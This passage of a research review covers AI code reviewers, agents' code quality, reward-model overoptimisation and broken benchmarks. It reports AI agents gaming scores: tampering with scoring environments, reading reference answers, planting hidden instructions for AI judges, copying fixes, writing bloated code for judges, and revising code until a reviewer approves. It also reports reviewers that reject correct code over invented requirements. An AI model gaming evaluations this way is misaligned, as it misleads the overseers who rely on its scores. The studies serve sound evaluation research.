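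Reviewers that saw only the changed lines rarely noticed such gaps. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accepted all nine omissions in one set of attempts, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of omissions. Giving the reviewers the full record of the agent's work didn't solve the problem either.

A reviewer might avoid relying on weak tests by noticing that they don't match the request. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge that the Qwen Team built to do this. It explores the codebase, runs commands, reads the tests and decides whether they check what the request asks for. The verdict is the majority of three votes. Given a few worked examples, the judge reached a precision and recall of about 79% against human labels. It was better at judging whether the request was clear, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 86%.

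When the Qwen Team also showed the judge the correct fix, the judge's recall on matching tests rose to 87%, but its precision fell to 76%. A reviewer at the shop would have no correct fix to look at. The team uses the judge to remove bad tasks from training data, where one wrong verdict in five may be tolerable because the team has plenty of tasks. The judge's verdict would be a weak basis for deciding that the three refund tests are enough.

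### What the reviewer reads before it judges

Even a capable AI reviewer can end up agreeing with the tests and the author instead of judging independently. It may read the test results and the author's explanation first. It may also be the same model as the author, or have been trained on similar signals. The author may also keep revising the code until the reviewer approves it.

Researchers have partly measured how seeing test results affects AI reviewers. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, it made most reviewers more lenient towards tricks. Guo and colleagues gave six reviewers the results of each project's official tests, and GPT-4.1 then judged all 122 patches in the main comparison correctly. With only an unverified structured summary, it caught 69% of the faulty patches but also rejected 62% of the good ones.

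This shows that reviewers follow test results, but not whether they rely on them too much, because the same tests determined which patches counted as correct. A reviewer that copied the test results without reading any code would also have scored 100%.

Guo and colleagues also tried tests that a model wrote from the issue and the patch, which is closer to what a team without official tests would have. They kept a test only if it failed before the patch was applied. Patches that then passed were correct 30% of the time, about the same rate as among all patches in the set that changed any code. A pass therefore seems to have given a reviewer almost no information about whether a patch was correct, although these tests settled only some of the cases, which may have been harder than average.

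The author's explanation could have a similar effect through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to information received early. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested models on detecting security flaws and found anchoring in all of them, but not always in the same direction. Six models responded as the researchers expected, GPT did the opposite, and Mistral's response depended on the kind of anchor. A confident explanation may therefore make some reviewers more suspicious.

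Hiding the author's explanation from a reviewer can also remove useful information. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, agents' own reports revealed 19 of the 24 omissions the researchers had introduced.

Without test results or an explanation from the code's author, models tend to be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether correct and faulty versions of short textbook functions met their descriptions. On one set of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2% of the faulty functions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. On a larger set, it accepted 7% and rejected 59%. When the researchers also asked GPT-4o to explain its verdict and suggest a fix, the share of correct functions it rejected on the first set rose from 26% to 73%. The models often reported logic errors that weren't there or invented requirements.

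These results are evidence against the idea that AI reviewers are lenient by nature. But an ordinary test would probably catch most of the planted faults, so the low acceptance rates are weak evidence of how reviewers handle faults that tests miss. Most of the models were also older, and real changes are rarely as small or as clearly described as the ones tested.

Hiding test results has a drawback, because the results could help such strict reviewers accept correct code more often. A team could ask the reviewer to record one verdict before seeing the results and another after. An engineer could then look at any objection the reviewer withdrew only because the tests had passed.

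Nobody seems to have measured directly how often passing tests lead an AI reviewer to accept an ordinary mistake. Researchers could show the same reviewer wrong patches that pass their visible tests, each with and without the test results. They would also need to include correct patches, because a reviewer that became stricter about everything would catch more faults without judging any better. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study the effect of the author's explanation, keeping the code identical and giving only one of two candidates a long note in its defense.

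### When the reviewer wrote the code

The effect of reviewing one's own code is better established. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to fix issues from SWE-bench and rate their own patches. They measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the official tests from those that failed. The score they used is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one:

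| Where the model rated its patch | Score |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In the next turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same response as the patch | 0.89 |

The drop came mainly from higher ratings for wrong patches. It disappeared when the researchers placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, so the layout of the conversation alone doesn't explain the drop. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference.

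This supports Anthropic's advice to use a reviewer that starts in a new conversation. But a new conversation removes only the favouritism. A model that wrongly believes the circle through three points is always the smallest one containing them will believe it in every conversation. The score of 0.99 measures only how well a model ranks patches. A reviewer could rank them almost perfectly and still reject half of the correct ones if it approved only patches with very high ratings.

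The experiment again uses the official tests as the standard of correctness, so it can't show how models rate their own patches when those patches pass the tests but are still wrong. The prompts were also simple, with one patch per conversation, while a real agent may take hundreds of steps before it reviews anything.

A model may give its own code higher marks because the code is better, rather than because the model is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that many studies of self-preference confuse the two, and proposes comparing a judge's scores with an independent measure of quality. For code, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures bias by subtracting the share of programs that pass their tests from the share that the judge accepts. If a reviewer accepts 80% of its own patches and 60% pass, the bias is 0.2. A judge with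 zero bias by this measure can still be inaccurate, because equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

A model reviewing its own code can also miss a fault that it is able to recognize. Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* describes an informal experiment of more than 3,000 trials, in which five models wrote code for ten common situations and then reviewed it. The models found the serious production fault in 13% of open-ended reviews, but found it every time when asked about the situation that would trigger it.

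One task involved a scheduler that runs recurring jobs. The models added a lock to stop two threads from colliding, and called the locking reasonable in their reviews. But the lock works only within one copy of the program, and companies often run two copies at once, so both could charge the same customer. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in their reviews, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time.

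The trial appeared on a blog without peer review, and its direct questions, such as "What happens if two copies run at once?", nearly gave away the answers. It also had no comparison with a separate reviewer, so it doesn't show that authorship caused the misses. The models may have taken an open-ended request to be about the code rather than how a company would run it. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer's instructions matter as much as its knowledge. At the shop, an engineer could add a question to every review of the payments module, such as what happens when a customer makes the same request twice, but the engineer has to think of the question first, as with a new test.

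### What training teaches a reviewer

Training a reviewer on test results could make it less independent of the tests, but so far this is only an argument. Suppose a developer trains a reviewer to predict whether code is correct, using test results as the answers. The 10 faults that the tests missed would be labeled as correct code in the training data. A reviewer that learned these labels perfectly would accept all 10, so using it alongside those tests would add nothing. One that learned them imperfectly might still catch some of the faults because of its earlier training.

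Training an AI reviewer on accepted comments could also narrow its attention to problems that engineers can check quickly. An engineer can act in seconds on a comment about a confusing name, but may need an hour to check a warning that two refunds arriving together could exceed the payment. If engineers skip such warnings, training makes the reviewer less likely to write them. Thumbs-up ratings would have the same effect if engineers prefer comments they can understand at a glance.

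The closest evidence is about training on people's preferences. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models predict which of two pieces of code developers prefer. Models fine-tuned as judges did about as well as general models. Both kinds were also influenced by the order in which they saw the two pieces, which has nothing to do with quality. The study concludes that current training methods don't address the causes of the mismatch with developers. These results show that training has not made judges reliable, but they don't show that it has made them less independent of the tests.

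Training an AI reviewer on test results could make it less independent of the tests. A developer could check this by comparing how many faults the reviewer finds that the tests miss, before and after training. If it finds fewer of these but more faults overall, its judgment has moved closer to the tests.

### Revising until the reviewer approves

If an agent has to satisfy a reviewer before it can finish, the reviewer's approval becomes a target as well. The Qwen Team measured this effect while training models to build web pages, which are hard to test automatically because they have to look good and be easy to use. One type of judge scored the pages using their source code and static screenshots, and models trained against it learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

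The team's alternative was a judge that evaluates the page in use. A model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a browser carries them out and records what happens. The judge then scores the recording along with the code. When models were trained against this judge, the length of their code stayed stable and they scored higher on test tasks. The judge gives little credit for extra code that does nothing when someone uses the page. A reviewer that requests the second refund has the same advantage over one that only reads the function.

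A judge can look reliable on average and still be a poor guide to a single change, and an engineer deciding whether to merge depends on the verdict for that change. On 671 web tasks, the Qwen Team's judges, working from screenshots and code, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did. But they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons (the comparisons presumably allowed ties, since the figure is below half). The judge model that best matched the human ranking agreed with people least often on individual comparisons.

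These experiments trained models against a judge. There is less evidence about an agent that revises a single pull request until the reviewer approves, so the size of that effect is a matter of argument. Take the 10 faults that got past the tests, and suppose the reviewer has a 30% chance of missing each one every time it reads the change. If the author resubmits without fixing the fault, the chance of at least one approval in five readings is

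1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

About 8 of the 10 faults would then get through instead of 3, which removes most of the benefit of an independent reviewer. This estimate is pessimistic, because a reviewer that catches the double refund will usually name it, and a capable agent will then fix it. A reviewer that remembers its earlier objection is also unlikely to miss the fault next time. The estimate is more realistic when the objection is vague, or when each review starts afresh and the author fixes only the symptom.

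Revising can also damage correct code. The reviewers in Jin and Chen's experiment rejected many correct functions, and an agent that needs approval will change a rejected function even if it was correct. A mistaken reviewer could plausibly do the same harm as the wrong tests in COBALT.

A team could hold out one AI reviewer, just as it holds out tests. This reviewer would read the finished change once, in a new conversation, and send any objections to an engineer instead of the agent. The engineer would have to deal with some false alarms, so the team may want to do this only for code such as the payments module.

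## Does code that passes satisfy maintainers and hold up in use?

An AI reviewer is still a check, even if a team saves it for the end. To get closer to what engineers want, researchers can ask maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which changes go into it, or follow the code after the merge. Both take far longer than running tests, so there are fewer results, and many describe models that newer ones have replaced.

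### Would a maintainer merge it?

In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written them to fix 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for more work. Nobody told them whether a person or a model had written it.

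The researchers mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, perhaps because maintainers disagree with each other or a project's standards change. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model would score 100% if the maintainers accepted its work as often as they accepted the human fixes.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on the benchmark's tests. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. That is about four in ten of the passing patches, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human fixes.

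The adjustment is rough. With only 47 human fixes, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted difference between about 16 and 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers' only mistake is to reject good work. If they sometimes accept bad work too, the adjusted scores overstate the models' performance. But some difference remains under any reasonable adjustment.

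The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Code quality" meant that the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. "Core functionality" meant that the patch had bugs or didn't fix the issue, and a third category covered patches that broke other code. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

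The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When the researchers counted patches at least 80% of the way there as successes, the difference from the test results was about the same. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, so the difference probably doesn't come from maintainers being fussy about final details.

The comparison disadvantages the agents because they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a pull request after the first review. The researchers think better prompts could fix many of the problems, and they don't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also had no tests or linter to run, because the projects' CI doesn't work on such old versions of the code. A linter would have resolved some style complaints before anyone read the patch.

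The study also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check of 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, found a valid fix for only one issue. But the 31 were not a random sample, and OpenAI's audit found many SWE-bench tests that reject correct code. If maintainers would have accepted some of the failed patches, the real difference is smaller than 24 points.

It is unclear whether the difference is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the figure was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026.

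### Passing patches that behave differently from the original fix

A maintainer who rejects a patch may object to what it does, how it is written, or both. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined only what patches do. They took the 877 patches from three agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and compared each with the project developers' own fix.

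SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still pass. Researchers first checked for this by running all of each project's tests, and on average 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

Next, they used a language model to write tests that pass with one version of the fix and fail with the other. They kept a test only if it gave the same result in repeated runs and exercised a function that the developers already tested directly. These tests showed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. The projects' own tests would have missed more than four fifths of those.

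One example comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point had none. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent instead skipped that check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The shop could end complaints about refused refunds in the same way, by no longer comparing refunds with payments.

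A differing patch can still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of them by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' reported scores by about six points. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

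The undecided cases help explain why maintainers are stricter than tests. In one, the issue called for saving a figure without an error but didn't specify whether part of the figure should still be available after loading. A maintainer would probably know. An agent has only the issue and the code, as the researchers did.

Even so, an error rate of 11% is well below the share of passing patches that the maintainers rejected. The two figures come from different agents and mostly different projects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that maintainers reject much passing code because of its quality or behaviour that nobody had specified.

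The passing patches also tended to do too much instead of too little. In 21 of the 77, the difference came from a change the developers hadn't made, and in only 4 from a change the agent had left out. Guo and colleagues found the opposite in failed patches, where missing code was the most common fault. The tests may explain this, because they are written to catch missing features and rarely catch extra ones.

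### When an agent has to extend its own code

Maintainers who reject verbose code are partly predicting that it will be hard to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents have to keep changing their own code. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. Later steps add two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that built the first version around Python has to rewrite much of it.

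At each step, the agent starts a new conversation with only the new requirements and its own earlier code, and it never sees the tests. None of the 15 models completed any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of steps. That figure is low partly because each step repeats the tests from earlier steps, so one early mistake can count many times. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of steps, and it passed the tests of the main features at 66.8% of steps.

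The researchers also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function and rises with every branch. Each function gets a weight:

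complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the payments module has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines with a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones weigh 20 each, so erosion is 160 / 240, or 67%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. The model wrote nearly identical pairs of branches for seven command-line options and never moved the repeated code into its own function.

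Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects, and they also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid:

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Steps fully passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |
| All agents | 0.68 | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt against bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

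On average, the agents' code was about twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose as the open-source code. But with the second prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded than the average open-source project and almost as concise. So the agents scored poorly partly because nobody asked them for better code. With most models, though, code written with the second prompt started out cleaner but still got worse from step to step.

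Agents' code also deteriorated faster than code in the open-source projects. Erosion grew by 0.026 per step, compared with a median of 0.005 between sampled versions of a project. The comparison is loose, because a step adds a whole feature and the changes between two versions may be much larger or smaller. The spread of AI tools has had little visible effect on the projects so far. Among 321 projects with enough history, median erosion was only 0.014 higher after January 2024 than before.

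The benchmark doesn't establish that eroded code causes later steps to fail. The pass rate on main features fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of the problems, but later steps may be harder. If erosion were the main cause, cleaner code should have passed more often, yet GPT-5.5 passed fewer steps with the second prompt. Problems of three to eight steps may be too short for clean code to help. Researchers could test whether erosion causes the failures by giving an agent the same final step twice, once with its own code and once with a well-designed version that passes the same earlier tests.

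An agent can also lower its erosion score without improving the code, just as it can meet a linter's limit on function length. If it split the 100-line function into four arbitrary pieces, each with a complexity of 5, erosion would fall from 67% to zero.

### Open-source projects after adopting Cursor

Real projects have people who can clean up after an agent, so their code might not decline in the same way. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. They identified these projects by their Cursor configuration files and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had none. They compared how the two groups changed over time, which cancels out trends that affected both.

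In the first month, projects added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but this gain in speed was gone after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a tool that inspects code much as a linter does, rose by 30%, and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. Duplication showed no clear change.

Much of this increase comes from having more code. A project that doubles in size will usually have about twice as many warnings, even if the new code is as good as the old. Once He and colleagues accounted for size and speed, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. The remaining 9% is better evidence that the agent wrote more complicated code than people would have.

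The researchers also found that projects with more warnings and complexity later added less code, and they describe a cycle in which poor quality cancels the gain in speed. But they estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the gain, far more than it did. They think many developers probably just stopped using Cursor. Projects that were still editing their Cursor files kept some of the extra speed, although their warnings and complexity also rose more. These results cover the agents of 2024 and early 2025, and companies with commercial products may be less willing than volunteers to give up on a tool.

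Warnings and complexity scores are proxies too. Like the shop's linter, SonarQube would probably miss the double refund, and its warning count includes false alarms. A faulty program can even get a better complexity score than a correct one. The faulty refund function makes one comparison, while a correct one would probably score as more complex because it also has to reject negative amounts and account for earlier refunds.

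### More code, but not much more software

If extra code is useful, some of it should reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the numbered versions that users install. Agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

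Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let x be the amount of code and h the human effort, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. Output is then

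((x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%.

On this account, a team could write good code and still release little more than before, so the small rise in releases is weak evidence of poor quality. A count of releases also doesn't measure their size, which can range from a corrected spelling mistake to a year's work.

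The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them, and a larger share of new apps found almost no users. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as the shop's refund page, which customers would have to use even if it worked badly.

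### A company that doubled its pull requests

A company can relieve the shortage of human effort by having people review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the Cursor study, describes a mid-sized software company that did this. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

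The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate, which compared developers with colleagues in the same month, was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two other methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

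The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common, whereas Goodhart's law would predict that engineers split their work into smaller pull requests. Features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so the increase did not consist of routine work. Output also rose when each developer started using AI and changed little when the target was announced. This is fairly good evidence that nobody was simply gaming the target, but weaker evidence that engineers did more useful work, because agents often write more lines than a task needs. The rise in bug fixes could also mean that there were more bugs, and the researchers had no records showing when the bugs first appeared.

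The burden fell on review, which wasn't part of the target. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks predicts this kind of shift.

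So far, the company's records show no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but this is a poor guide to quality because the company had changed how it decided what to merge.

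Revert rates can also hide bad changes. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times. A team that used to have 20 reverts in 1,000 pull requests would now have 28 in 1,800, so its rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6% even though it had more bad changes to undo. A revert also happens only if someone notices the fault and removes the change instead of repairing it. If the shop's accountant found the double refunds after three months, an engineer would probably add the missing total in a new pull request, which wouldn't count as a revert. A badly designed change that still works is even less likely to be reverted. He and colleagues make a similar point, and conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

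A company could learn more by tracing each serious failure back to the change that caused it, then counting failures per 1,000 changes merged in each period. It would have to wait long enough for slow faults to appear, and it would still miss failures that nobody reported. The shop could check refunds more directly by comparing the payment provider's records with its orders every night and listing each order on which the customer was refunded more than they paid.

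## Does the same drift appear in other automated evaluation?

Many test suites in the software studies covered only part of what engineers wanted, so the gap between passing tests and giving engineers what they wanted could come from weak tests rather than from aiming at a score in general. Automatic scoring is also used for chatbot answers, school essays and image classifiers, and in some of these fields researchers have measured true quality alongside the score.

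### Reward models and the point where more search does harm

The most careful measurements come from a 2022 paper on reward models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers then train a chatbot to score well on it. Checking the chatbot's true quality at every step would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a chatbot against a small model and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

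They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the small model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. The researchers measured how far each method moved from the starting chatbot using the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. Because it behaves like a squared distance, they took its square root, d. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

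The true reward, measured from the starting chatbot, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it fades, and both differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n selection, and that they are 0.6 and 0.24 for reinforcement learning:

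| Distance moved (d) | Answers to choose from | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.81 |
| 12 | – | – | 0.04 |

Best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2, and reinforcement learning peaks at a d of about 4.5. With best-of-n, picking from 22,000 answers is no better than picking from six, and picking from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The small model's score rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at the score would see no reason to stop.

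Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after seeing all the data. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism.

True reward fell more gently when the reward model was larger or had been trained on more comparisons. The size of the chatbot mattered less than the researchers expected. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits its scorer sooner. However, the researchers compared only two sizes, and neither chatbot was capable of deliberate cheating.

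A team can also use the formula to estimate how much it might gain by replacing the scorer during training. If developers train a fresh reward model for each of k equal stages, the true reward should rise by β × d × log k. In the example, splitting the move to d = 4 into two stages would raise it from 1.07 to about 1.73. That supports the Qwen Team's advice to keep rebuilding the verifier, but Gao and colleagues derived the result without testing it, and it can't hold for very large k.

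### What later experiments confirm

Other researchers have found the same rise and fall in different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact curve. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a theoretical result that best-of-n selection over-optimizes when n is large and the reward model's error is fixed.

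Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of preference data changes the peak. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain is about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

K is the KL divergence, which equals d². M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a prompt, and σ is the spread in quality among answers. While K is below log(p × M), the gain grows in proportion to d. Once K passes that limit, the comparisons contain no more information for the search to use. Supporting a little more search takes far more data. Moving the limit from d = 3 to d = 4 raises K from 9 to 16, which requires e⁷, or about 1,100, times as many comparisons.

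They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward grew with the square root of log M, and this relationship explained about 95% to 99% of the variation. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the preferences. For the smallest reward models, plain log M fitted about equally well. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a model's preferences as the truth, so neither experiment measures any difference between those preferences and what people want.

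A model's distance from its starting point is also an unreliable warning sign. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that, under one training method, models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediately collapsing. A model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at similar distances. Developers therefore can't assume that a distance that was safe in one training run will be safe in the next.

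### Long answers, constant answers and nonsense essays

Writing long answers is a familiar way to exploit an automatic judge. Gao and colleagues mention that, in other experiments, optimised chatbots wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The Qwen Team's experiments with web pages showed that the problem persisted in 2026.

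AlpacaEval, a ranking of chatbots, has an AI judge compare each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In 2024, after its developers had corrected the scores for length, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues tested it with a "model" that returned the same text for every question. This "model" achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. Because the researchers designed the text to fool the judge, the result shows how badly the ranking could fail, but not how often ordinary chatbots fooled it.

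Simpler scorers can make a similar mistake. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that τ-bench, which tests agents in conversations where they use software tools, counted empty responses as successes, so an agent could get credit for doing nothing.

Automated essay scorers had this weakness long before chatbots. They learn to predict examiners' marks from features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. A scorer can agree closely with examiners on ordinary essays and still reward nonsense, because pupils who write long essays with a wide vocabulary usually make sense as well. For the same reason, an AI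 reviewer's agreement with engineers on ordinary pull requests is weak evidence that its approval will still be reliable when agents revise their code until it approves.

### High scores without doing the tasks

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that an agent could score highly on eight influential benchmarks for AI agents without doing any of the work. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), their exploit agent scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

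A month later, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) described an automated version of the audit. It produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks tested, and the exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine. Each exploit had to run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to an agent during a normal evaluation.

The audit found 219 flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes. Some benchmarks ran the scoring program in an environment that the agent could change, or trusted results that the agent's own code could influence. Others left the reference answers where the agent could get them. One class consists of hidden instructions to an AI judge, much like the trick used on AlpacaEval. Better tests would not fix most of these flaws, because even thorough tests don't help if the agent can change the recorded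 result.

Luo and colleagues distinguish between openings an agent could use, which the audit shows, and what agents did in real runs. Some models do use such openings. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang, Li and colleagues report that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories.

The Berkeley researchers also repaired four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. Repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The share fell to zero within three rounds on OSWorld and WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. A different attacker might still find exploits, but these repairs suggest that careless design causes much of the problem.

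### Image classifiers after a decade of reuse

Machine-learning researchers had long worried that reusing the same test images would exaggerate progress. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two labelled image collections that had been popular for almost ten years. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could and ran existing classifiers on the new test sets.

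Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. At first this looks like Goodhart's law. But if researchers had been tuning their classifiers to the old images, each improvement on those images should have brought a smaller one on the new images. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new images was about

1.11 × accuracy on the old images − 20.2

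A classifier that scored 70% on the old images scored about 57.5% on the new ones, while one that scored 80% scored about 68.6%. A 10-point improvement on the old images therefore corresponded to about 11 points on the new ones. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed.

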